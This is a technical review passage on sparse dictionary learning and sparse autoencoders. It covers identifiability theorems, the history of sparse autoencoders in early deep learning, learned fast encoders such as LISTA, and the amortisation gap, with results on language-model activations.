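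Nelson and colleagues proved that two autoencoders must nearly agree under these main conditions:

- Atoms that are active on any two inputs are close enough to perpendicular, taken together, to satisfy a version of the restricted isometry property.
- For every atom, there are two inputs whose codes have only that atom in common, and no two atoms always occur together.
- The coefficients on each support vary in all directions.
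- The reconstruction error is small on every input.

After publication, they checked the argument with the proof assistant Lean, found the condition on the coefficients too weak, and strengthened it.

Even in the best case, their condition limits the error to 1/(24√k) of the length of the longest input, which is less than 1 percent for k = 40. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, the squared error was about 0.15 to 0.18 for activations of length one, so a typical error was about 40 percent of the length. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the autoencoders they trained.

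The experiments directly measure how closely two runs agree. Each row of the table adds a change to the model in the row above, starting from a standard autoencoder that keeps the 40 largest coefficients. Similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. Overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder on Pythia-160M | Squared error | Similarity | Overlap |
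|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Allows negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Adds a penalty on overlapping atoms | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Adds a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means two runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active atoms, and 0.631 means about 31. Allowing negative coefficients accounts for the whole improvement here. The version with all three changes reconstructs the data best, but its runs agree least with each other, although they agreed almost perfectly on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that separate training runs get stuck in different solutions.

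Two encoders that share a dictionary can still produce dissimilar codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two such encoders can reconstruct every input equally well while using different atoms.

### Why a network might have a true dictionary

All of this assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed atoms. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, derive that structure for a network trained to classify, developing an argument Klindt and colleagues outlined in 2025. They assume that hidden variables generate the data through an invertible function, that the log-probabilities of the labels are linear in those variables up to a normalising constant, and that training finds the best possible solution. If the layer has enough dimensions for that linear relationship, the part of the activation that affects the labels is a linear function of the hidden variables.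 If it has too few, the best solution is generally nonlinear.

If each input also has at most k nonzero hidden variables and the true linear map has a spark above 2k, the network's map inherits that spark, so every activation has a unique k-sparse code. This guarantees a unique code for a known map, but a researcher has to learn the map as well. In their tests on artificial data, supervised sparse decoding recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly at every k they tried, while unsupervised dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with one active variable and did notably worse with more. When k = 1, very little data is needed to determine the dictionary, so the shortfall there probably comes from the algorithm.

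Peng and colleagues assume that a true sparse dictionary exists, with M atoms and at most K active at once. They prove that if every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients, no well-conditioned dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer than K active atoms, and any well-conditioned dictionary with fewer than M atoms must sometimes use at least 2K. This result goes beyond the earlier theorems, which fix the size and sparsity of the alternative dictionary in advance.

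In practice M is unknown and probably larger than any dictionary we train. So they also proved that a dictionary smaller than M still recovers the most common atoms, provided that it has the right K, its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and no atom nearly always accompanies another. This guarantee is weak because it covers a number of atoms proportional to √m if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, and √m is only 362 for a dictionary of m = 131,072 atoms.

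Their experiments found much more agreement than that. In dictionaries of 4,096 atoms for two embedding models, about 70 percent of the atoms had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 atoms. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of atoms matched, compared with a median of 1 percent for PCA. This is better evidence than agreement between repeated runs, because a merger that depends on one collection of text or one dictionary size should disappear when the collection or size changes. But a match required a cosine of only 0.7, which allows angles up to about 45 degrees, compared with about 8 degrees in the K-SVD test.

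## Sparse autoencoders in early deep learning

### Why hidden units needed a constraint

Between about 2006 and 2012, deep learning researchers used sparse codes mainly to build better classifiers, so they cared less about whether a dictionary was the true one than about whether it improved classification.

Labelled examples were scarce, but unlabelled images were plentiful. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, reports that a convolutional network trained only on labelled images classified only 20 percent of images correctly on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with 30 examples per class. Researchers usually responded by designing features by hand, which Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, describes as years of slow work by hundreds or thousands of people.

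Deep networks were also hard to train. Glorot and Bengio (2010) wrote in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that nobody seems to have trained them successfully before 2006, and that the methods that then worked relied on new ways of initialising or training the weights. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced one such method, layer-by-layer pretraining, in 2006. The first layer learns from unlabelled data, its outputs become the data for the second layer, and so on. Labels are used only at the end, when supervised training adjusts the whole network.

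Each layer therefore needs a training objective that doesn't use labels, and an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. Its encoder computes α = f(Wx + b), its decoder computes x̂ = Dα + c, where D is the dictionary, and training reduces ‖x − x̂‖². The first autoencoders had fewer hidden units than inputs, and Ng notes that simple autoencoders often learn something very similar to PCA. The success of sparse coding then drew researchers to overcomplete codes, as *Representation Learning* (2012) recounts.

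An autoencoder with more hidden units than inputs can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without learning anything about the data, by copying each input through some of its units and leaving the rest at zero.

### An adaptive threshold

In 2006, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, placed a thresholding function between the encoder and the decoder. If zᵢ is the value of unit i before this function, its output is

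αᵢ = ηe^(βzᵢ) / ζᵢ, with ζᵢ = ηe^(βzᵢ) + (1 − η)ζᵢ′,

where ζᵢ′ is the value of ζᵢ at the previous training example. The denominator is a running average of e^(βzᵢ), so a unit's output is high only when its value is well above its own recent level.

For natural images they set η to 0.02 and β to 1. If a unit's value has been 0 for a long time, its output is 0.02, and the value has to rise to 3.9 for the output to reach one half. That rise also increases the running average, so on the next example the unit needs a value of 4.6 to output one half again. No unit can stay highly active for long, which removes the need for the rescaling that Olshausen and Field used.

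Ordinary backpropagation fails with this function because its slope is close to zero most of the time, so almost no error signal reaches the encoder. Ranzato and colleagues instead treated z as a variable to solve for and minimised

½‖z − Wx‖² + ½‖x − Dα‖².

For each patch, they started z at the encoder's output and improved it by gradient descent, then updated W and D by a small step. The first term trains the encoder to predict the z that gradient descent finds, so that new inputs don't need this optimization. Later work on fast encoders developed this idea.

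The method learned 200 localized, oriented filters from 100,000 image patches in under half an hour. Ranzato and colleagues also used it to initialise the first layer of a convolutional network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. This lowered the test error from 0.70 to 0.60 percent, or from 0.49 to 0.39 percent when they added distorted copies of the training images. Each improvement amounts to ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. The 0.39 percent error was the lowest anyone had reported, but Ranzato and colleagues acknowledged that it didn't differ statistically from the previous record of 0.40 percent.

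### Target firing rates

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, added sparsity to the deep belief networks that Hinton and colleagues had pretrained layer by layer. Each layer of such a network is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model whose hidden units are either on or off. Training makes the observed data more probable under the model. Lee and colleagues added the penalty

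λ Σⱼ (p − qⱼ)²,

where qⱼ is the average probability that unit j is on across the training examples, and p is a low target. They used 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second.

On patches of natural images, the sparse network's first layer learned edges like those of simple cells, and its second layer combined them into contours, corners and junctions. Lee and colleagues compared the second layer with published recordings from monkeys viewing angles made of two lines. The recordings came from V2, the visual area that receives signals from V1. In V2, 22 percent of the recorded neurons responded most strongly to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 17 percent of second-layer units in the sparse network and 2 percent in an ordinary network. With careful tuning, the ordinary network could also learn edges in its first layer, but its second layer still rarely combined them into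 corners.

This is a better test than matching edges again, because many methods produce edges. But Lee and colleagues wrote that the result "by no means indicates that the cortex is a sparse RBM". They thought it more likely that contours and corners are basic to the statistics of natural images, in which case other algorithms might find them too.

Ng's lecture notes apply a target rate to an autoencoder whose hidden units have outputs between 0 and 1. If ρ̂ⱼ is the average output of unit j over the training set and ρ is the target, the penalty is a constant times

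Σⱼ [ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities ρ and ρ̂ⱼ. With a target of 0.05, a unit with an average activation of 0.2 adds 0.05 ln 0.25 + 0.95 ln 1.1875 = 0.094. The table compares this penalty with the squared one for the same target.

| Average output of the unit | KL penalty | Squared penalty |
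|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.0024 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.0016 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.094 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.2025 |

The KL penalty is higher for a unit that is almost never active (0.001) than for one that is active at four times the target level (0.2). The squared penalty is higher for the overactive unit, so it does less to keep units in use. With 100 hidden units and whitened 10 × 10 pixel patches, Ng obtained edge detectors at different positions and angles.

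### Rarely active units and sparse codes

A target rate limits each unit's average activity across the dataset. It doesn't limit how many units are active on a given input, and a code is sparse only if that number is small. The table shows four ways 100 hidden units could behave when the target is 0.05.

| Behaviour | Active units per input | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Five units are fully on for each input, and all units take equal turns | 5 | 0 |
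| All units are fully on for one input in 20 and off for the rest | 100 or 0 | 0 |
| Every unit outputs 0.05 on every input | 100, all weakly | 0 |
| The same five units are fully on for every input | 5 | Infinite |

The penalty does not distinguish between the first three. The reconstruction error rules out the extreme versions of the second and third, because those codes carry almost no information about the input. But as Makhzani and Frey (2013) point out in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, nothing guarantees that every input gets a sparse code. The thresholding function of Ranzato and colleagues has the same limitation, since it compares each unit only with its own past values.

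In the fourth case, every code is sparse but 95 units are useless. An L1 penalty doesn't rule this out because it adds up the coefficients of each input separately. A good dictionary needs few active atoms per input and some use for every atom.

### Keeping the k largest

Makhzani and Frey imposed the limit on each input directly. Their encoder uses the transpose of the dictionary:

1. Compute z = Dᵀx + b.
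2. Keep the k largest entries of z and set the others to zero, which gives the code α.
3. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Dα + c and its squared error.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent, through the k selected units only.

For the point (1, 1) and the three atoms of the earlier examples, z is (1, 1, 1.4) if the biases are zero. With k = 2, the encoder keeps d₃ and one of the other two, say d₁. Orthogonal matching pursuit picked the same two atoms but then refitted their coefficients to 0.25 for d₁ and 1.25 for d₃. The autoencoder leaves them at 1 and 1.4, so the reconstruction is (1.84, 1.12), which is much too large because the two atoms overlap and both inner products include the shared part. This error can only be corrected by changing the weights during training.

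Makhzani and Frey derived their method from an iterative algorithm that alternates between choosing k atoms and refitting the coefficients. The autoencoder makes the first choice and replaces the refitting with a gradient step. For noiseless data with positive coefficients, they proved that a single pass finds the correct support if

kμ ≤ (smallest coefficient) / (2 × largest coefficient),

where μ is the coherence. With μ = 1/48 and equal coefficients, this allows 24 active atoms, the same as the guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit. If the largest coefficient is five times the smallest, it allows only four. The limit for orthogonal matching pursuit doesn't change, because that algorithm removes the contribution of the large atoms before it looks for the small ones.

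They also argued that a trained autoencoder must have an incoherent dictionary, since its encoder finds supports that reconstruct the data well. This doesn't follow, because low coherence is sufficient but not necessary for finding the right support, and a support that reconstructs the data well may still be wrong.

When k is small, the units that the network selects early in training improve and so get selected again, while the rest receive no gradient and stay "dead". Makhzani and Frey started with k = 100 and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training, so that every unit had a chance to learn.

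Researchers compared features on MNIST by training a simple classifier on the outputs of several networks with 1,000 hidden units each. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore deliberately corrupted inputs, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training.

| Features | Test error |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.81% |
| Denoising autoencoder with dropout | 1.60% |
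| k-sparse, trained with 10 active units | 2.10% |
| k-sparse, trained with 25 active units | 1.35% |
| k-sparse, trained with 40 active units | 1.54% |

With only 10 active units (k = 10), the atoms were too global to split a digit into parts. The best result came from training with 25 active units and keeping 75 for classification, so the most useful code was less sparse than the one the dictionary had learned to produce. The k-sparse network lost its advantage once supervised training adjusted all the weights, with an error of 1.08 percent compared with 1.05 percent for an autoencoder with dropout.

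### A unit that responds to faces

In the most ambitious project of the period, Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder with a billion parameters on frames from 10 million YouTube videos (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The sparsity penalty took the square root of the sum of squared outputs for each small group of neighbouring filters, then added up the results. Like an L1 penalty on groups, it favours few active groups but lets several filters in the same group respond together.

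Le and colleagues then checked whether any single unit could separate 13,026 pictures of faces from about 24,000 other pictures.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the untrained network | 67.0% |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

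They used the labels of the test pictures to pick the best unit and its threshold, which inflates the 81.7 percent, but they picked the filters the same way. When they removed the training images in which a face detector found a face (third row), the unit lost most of its advantage, so the network had learned its response from the faces in the videos. Other units responded to cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75 and 77 percent.

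At 81.7 percent accuracy, the unit still made about half as many errors as always answering "no face" would, so "face-selective" is a fairer description than "face detector". But the experiment showed that a unit can come to respond to a recognisable concept without labels.

Le and colleagues also trained the network to recognise 22,000 categories of object, using labelled photographs from the large ImageNet collection. It reached 15.8 percent accuracy, compared with 9.3 percent for the best earlier method. The same network without unsupervised pretraining reached 13.6 percent, so pretraining accounted for about a third of the improvement.

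### Random patches as a dictionary

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, asked whether sparse coding owed its success in image recognition to the dictionary or to the way of computing the code. They obtained dictionaries of 1,600 atoms in several ways and combined each one with several encoders. The simplest encoder computes two features for each atom,

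max(0, ⟨dⱼ, x⟩ − t) and max(0, −⟨dⱼ, x⟩ − t),

with a fixed threshold t. This is the first step of ISTA from an empty code, with a step size of one and the positive and negative coefficients kept apart. Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, later showed that such features are an approximate solution to a non-negative sparse coding problem.

The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, measured by cross-validation.

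| Source of the dictionary | One atom per patch | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.8% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random image patches | 70.1% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 68.8% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse coding | 70.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, k = 10 | 70.7% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

Excluding the noise dictionary, accuracy within a column varies by at most about three points between dictionaries, while allowing more than one atom per patch adds six to nine points. On the separate test set, random patches with the soft threshold scored 79.1 percent, and the best learned dictionary of the same size scored 80.1 percent. On NORB, a set of pictures of toys, random patches with a sparse coding encoder scored 95.0 percent, better than any earlier published result.

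The simple encoder, a soft threshold, did worse than sparse coding when labels were scarce. On Caltech-101, with 30 examples per class, sparse coding reached 72.6 percent accuracy whether the dictionary was learned or made of random examples. The soft threshold reached 67.7 percent with the learned dictionary and 64.3 percent with the random one.

Coates and Ng suggested that a dictionary only has to "roughly tile" the space of inputs, so that every input has a few atoms close to it. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, which have fewer atoms to cover the space.

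If image patches are sums of a few atoms, a dictionary made of randomly chosen patches contains mostly mixtures of atoms, so it misrepresents how the data arise. Classifiers that use its codes are still almost as accurate as those that use codes from a learned dictionary. Good accuracy on a task is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's atoms are the true ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found much the same with autoencoders for language models. Autoencoders whose atoms or encoder weights stayed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. They also tested four modern designs on artificial data with 3,200 known atoms, some much more common than others. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the atoms, though they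 explained about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, which keeps the k largest activations for each input, recovered 43 percent of the atoms, and it recovered nearly all of them when every atom was equally common.

### From pretraining to interpretation

Unsupervised pretraining lost its main purpose when supervised training began to work without it. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) used rectified units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged, so an active unit passes the error signal back at full strength. The S-shaped functions of earlier networks flatten out, which weakens the signal. With large labelled datasets, the rectified networks reached their best performance without pretraining, though unlabelled data could still help when labels were few.

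In 2012, a convolutional network with rectified linear units (ReLUs) and dropout won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin after training only on labelled images. Sparse hidden activations remained common because a ReLU outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, but fewer researchers now needed a separate algorithm to produce them.

Researchers returned to sparse autoencoders in the 2020s because they wanted to interpret the hidden units themselves. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) cites both Ng's notes and Makhzani and Frey as the origin of the architecture. The basic modern version computes α = ReLU(Wx + b) and usually has an L1 penalty instead of a target activation rate. SPINE, an autoencoder for word embeddings, still uses a form of the target rate.

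Later work uses the k-sparse rule almost unchanged, under the name TopK. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) applies it to a language model and initializes the decoder as the transpose of the encoder, whereas Makhzani and Frey kept the two tied throughout training.

The problem of dead units also returned. The TopK autoencoders in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had almost none by the end of training, thanks to the remedy mentioned earlier, which trains unused units on what the others fail to reconstruct. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts this remedy to a model in which several layers of a transformer share a single limit of K active units.

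## Fast encoders in place of a search for each input

ISTA, FISTA and matching pursuit run a new search for every data point. A sparse autoencoder's encoder instead computes the code with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that FISTA typically needs 100 to 300 steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as the encoder's single pass.

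Training the encoder also takes computation, but researchers do it only once, however many inputs they encode later. This is called amortised inference. It is less accurate than a separate search for each input, because the same fixed function has to work for every input.

### Predicting the optimal code

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained an encoder to imitate the search. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition, minimises

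‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ + γ‖α − F(x)‖², with F(x) = G tanh(Wx + b).

F is the encoder, and the diagonal matrix G scales each of its outputs. The first two terms are the usual sparse coding cost, and the third keeps the code close to the encoder's prediction. For each image patch x, training goes through these steps:

1. Compute F(x) and use it as the starting code.
2. Hold the dictionary and the encoder fixed, and improve α by gradient descent on the whole cost.
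3. Hold α fixed, and move D, W, b and G a small step downhill.
4. Rescale the atoms to length one.

After training, F(x) alone gives the code.

If γ is zero, the encoder does not affect the codes or the dictionary, and the method is close to Olshausen and Field's. As γ grows without limit, the code has to equal F(x), and the method becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set γ to 1. They mention, without giving numbers, that the autoencoder version worked well when there were about as many atoms as dimensions, but that a finite γ gave better features for highly overcomplete dictionaries. Today's sparse autoencoders are highly overcomplete and have no separate search during training.

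On 20,000 patches of 9 × 9 pixels, with 64 atoms, the encoder only roughly approximated the exact codes. Its squared error was about half the variance of those codes. An encoder trained separately, with the exact codes as its targets, had about the same error, so joint training wasn't the cause. But the encoder was more than 100 times faster than an exact solver, and over 800 times faster at the sparsity that gave the best recognition accuracy.

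On Caltech-101, the encoder's codes also led to better recognition than exact codes of the same sparsity, perhaps partly because they were more stable. When atoms overlap, a slight change in the input can make the exact code swap one atom for another. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set the encoder's small outputs to zero to make its codes as sparse as the exact ones, and found that its coefficients still switched between positive, zero and negative less often across consecutive frames of a video.

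### One pass with three atoms

The three-atom example shows how a single pass can fail. The atoms are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder's weights are tied to the dictionary, so each unit computes the inner product of its atom with the input. For x = (1.2, 1.6), which is 2d₃, the inner products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All three units respond although d₃ alone is enough, and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice the input.

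Subtracting a threshold of 1.6 from each inner product and applying a ReLU sets the outputs for d₁ and d₂ to zero. It also reduces the output for d₃ to 0.4 and misses every instance of d₃ with a coefficient of 1.6 or less. Even if each point contains only one atom, thresholds can identify it reliably only if the largest coefficient is less than 1.25 times the smallest. Keeping only the largest output solves this case, but keeping the k largest with k = 2 adds d₂ to the code for 2d₃.

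Untied weights remove part of the problem. If the d₁ unit has weights (1, −0.75), it outputs 1 for d₁ and exactly 0 for any amount of d₃. With weights (−1.33, 1), the d₂ unit likewise outputs 1 for d₂ and 0 for any amount of d₃. Each unit also outputs 0 for the other's atom, because the weighted sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

No choice of weights does this for the d₃ unit, because d₃ is a combination of the other two atoms. A linear probe for d₃ faces the same obstacle. If the unit's weighted sum is 1 for d₃, it is at least 0.71 for at least one of d₁ and d₂. The unit therefore still needs a threshold, and the best weights only widen the workable range of coefficients from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 1.4.

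A second step solves this. For inputs with no negative coordinates, the exact code with the smallest L1 norm has

α₃ = 1.25(x₂ − α₂),

where x₂ is the second coordinate of x and α₂ is the output of the d₂ unit. The d₃ unit needs to know how much of the input d₂ accounts for, and that number isn't available until the d₂ unit has computed it.

| Input | Inner products | Tied weights, threshold 1.6 | Untied weights, two steps |
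|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₃ = (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6, 2.0) | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0, 2) |
| d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8, 1.0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| d₂ = (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1.4) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0, 1.25) |

No encoder could do better on the last row, because nothing in the point (1, 1) reveals that d₁ and d₂ produced it.

### A few learned steps of ISTA

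Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, built this kind of competition into the encoder. They started from ISTA, whose update we can rearrange as

α ← soft(Wₑx + Sα, θ), with Wₑ = ηDᵀ, S = I − ηDᵀD and θ = ηλ.

The matrix S represents the interaction between atoms. With the three atoms and η = 0.5, its entry is −0.3 for d₁ and d₃ and −0.4 for d₂ and d₃, so a large coefficient on d₃ lowers the other two. Statisticians call this explaining away. Gregor and LeCun give the example of two edge filters with nearly the same orientation. If an edge matches one of them, the code should use only that filter, but a one-pass encoder computes each output independently and activates both.

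ISTA's inhibition is slow, taking 16 steps to silence d₁ and d₂ in the earlier example. Learned ISTA (LISTA) runs a small, fixed number of steps and treats Wₑ, S and θ as weights to learn. Gregor and LeCun first compute the optimal codes for a set of training inputs with a conventional solver. They then backpropagate through all the steps, adjusting the weights to reduce the squared difference between LISTA's output and those codes. The resulting network has one layer per step, and all layers share the same weights.

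LISTA can need fewer steps than ISTA because it only has to work for inputs like those in its training data. Moreau and Bruna (2017) note in *Understanding the Learned Iterative Soft Thresholding Algorithm with matrix factorization* that ISTA and FISTA don't use the distribution of the inputs. But LISTA's accuracy on other kinds of input isn't guaranteed, and running it for more steps than it was trained with may not bring it closer to the optimal code, whereas ISTA always converges.

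The speed-up that Gregor and LeCun highlight comes from a related method that applies the same idea to coordinate descent. Coordinate descent updates one coefficient at a time, always the one that would change most, and they describe it as considerably faster than FISTA. The learned version reached the same error with a tenth of the computation. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA itself uses 10 to 20 layers in place of more than 100 FISTA iterations.

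### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is how much worse an encoder's codes are than the best codes for the same dictionary. With the three atoms, x = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.5, the lasso code (0, 0, 1.5) has a loss of 0.875, with 0.125 from the error and 0.75 from the coefficients. A tied encoder with a threshold of 0.5 gives (0.7, 1.1, 1.5), which has a loss of 1.975, so the gap for this input is 1.10. When researchers know the true codes, they often measure how well each method recovers them instead.

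A small gap between the encoder and a full search is useful only if the objective is suitable. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that the usual objective is unsuitable for images because it treats neighbouring patches as unrelated. When they added terms that link neighbouring patches, autoencoders recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings. A more accurate search under the usual objective wouldn't add those links.

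O'Neill and Klindt proved that the gap can't be zero for an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU. In the 2025 version of their paper, with Alim Gumran as a third author, they assume that the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, that codes with up to k atoms are recoverable in principle, and that k is at least 2. Under these assumptions, no such encoder recovers all of these codes exactly, even if we ignore the signs of the coefficients.

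Suppose, for contradiction, that the encoder is always right. The d₁ unit must output 1 for both d₁ and d₁ + d₂. A ReLU doesn't change positive values, so the unit's weighted sum for d₂ must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so each unit's sum is zero for every atom but its own. With the three atoms, the d₃ unit can't meet this condition, as the example showed. In general, the sums of all m units for all m atoms would form a matrix of rank m, but the inputs have only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d.

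Two-atom codes aren't unique in the three-atom dictionary, so no method could recover them all. The theorem matters because the same contradiction arises in larger dictionaries where the codes are unique and L1 minimisation finds them.

The result concerns exact recovery of the coefficients for every possible code, so an encoder that is off by a tiny amount on one rare input counts as a failure. It doesn't establish how large the gap is on typical data, and it doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or steps, such as LISTA. O'Neill and Klindt point out that the result is compatible with earlier proofs that one-pass encoders probably find the right support when the codes are random and the weights start near the true dictionary.

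### How large the gap is in practice

To measure the gap, O'Neill and Klindt generated data from 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true coefficients and the best-matching learned ones. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder when both were trained directly on the true codes. Optimising the code for each input scored highest when they supplied only the true dictionary. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding beat the standard autoencoder by over 10 percent on the codes and about 10 percent on the dictionary. With 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions, the standard encoder's disadvantage in predicting known codes was slightly larger.

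They also learned 16,896 atoms from the activations of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of text. To score interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o described what activated an atom, and a second copy used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The score is the F1 of these predictions, which penalizes both missed examples and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

| Encoder | Squared error | Active atoms per token | Unused atoms | Median F1 |
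|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer and a ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One additional hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer improved both the fit and the interpretability scores, which is evidence against the worry that a stronger encoder would find meaningless features. However, an atom that is easy to describe isn't necessarily one that the language model uses. The search for each input didn't have the same advantage. Its error was larger, but the comparison is difficult because it used about half as many atoms per token (not counting coefficients below 0.00001), and O'Neill and Klindt say they hadn't optimised their implementation for experiments of this size.

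### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that sharing one encoder across all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether replacing the encoder is enough. They generated artificial data from dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 atoms, with up to ten active in each point. One chosen atom appeared only with atoms from the first half of the dictionary in the training data, and only with atoms from the second half in the test for new combinations.

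When FISTA had the true dictionary, its coefficients correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher on familiar combinations and 0.83 or higher on new ones, at every size. A classifier trained on FISTA's codes was about 97 percent accurate on new combinations at judging whether the chosen atom's coefficient was above one half. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the codes.

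They then kept the dictionaries of trained sparse autoencoders and found the codes with FISTA instead of the encoder. This mostly made little difference because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions, and correlations stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and updates to the atoms, reached correlations of 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked.

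The TopK autoencoder with 100 atoms was an exception, in that its encoder was a large part of the problem. Using the autoencoder's dictionary, FISTA reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations, but only about half the atoms that the encoder selected were correct.

These results don't rule out the encoder as a cause, because an autoencoder learns its atoms from the codes its encoder produces during training. If the codes are wrong, the updates to the atoms are wrong too, and replacing the encoder afterwards doesn't undo them. Experiments on artificial data in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* support this explanation. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, replacing a one-pass encoder with a five-step one modelled on LISTA lowered the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised the similarity of dictionaries from different training runs from 0.933 to 0.999.

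Classical dictionary learning also did poorly with large dictionaries in the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. The correlation between its coefficients and the true ones fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 atoms. They conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. But they used 5,000 training points at every size, so each atom was active in about 500 points when there were 100 atoms, and in only about five when there were 10,000. In a separate test with 100 atoms, raising the number of points from 100 to 1,000 improved the correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the failure at large sizes may therefore come from too little data.

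More data didn't fix the autoencoders' poor performance. With 100 atoms, the ReLU and TopK versions levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 as the data grew to 100,000 points, and a third type got worse.

### Results on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on language-model activations, where nobody knows the true atoms. For each of eight text datasets, they trained classifiers on the codes from each method and on the raw activations. The dictionaries had 16,384 atoms for Gemma-2-2B and 2,048 for the much smaller Pythia-70M. The autoencoder for Gemma was a TopK model. The table shows mean accuracy over three training runs.

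| Input to the classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from dictionary learning with FISTA | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| Codes from a sparse autoencoder | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, dictionary learning beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and made about 22 percent fewer errors on average. It beat the raw activations by only 0.17 points and did worse than them on two datasets. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of better atoms from that of better codes, because the two methods differed in both.

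DB-KSVD, which also searches for a code for each input, performed about as well as the newer autoencoders on most of its benchmarks. This is compatible with the 1.2-point lead, which is small and comes from a different kind of test. The sparse probing test for DB-KSVD limits the classifier to a few atoms per concept, so the score depends on how well the dictionary isolates the concept. A classifier trained on the full code can combine many atoms, so it can score well whenever the code preserves the information, even if the concept is spread over several atoms. On the image model DINOv2, DB-KSVD likewise explained more variance than the autoencoder but did worse when the classifier could use only one atom.

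The algorithms also differ. DB-KSVD fixes the number of active atoms for each input, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues fixed the L1 penalty.

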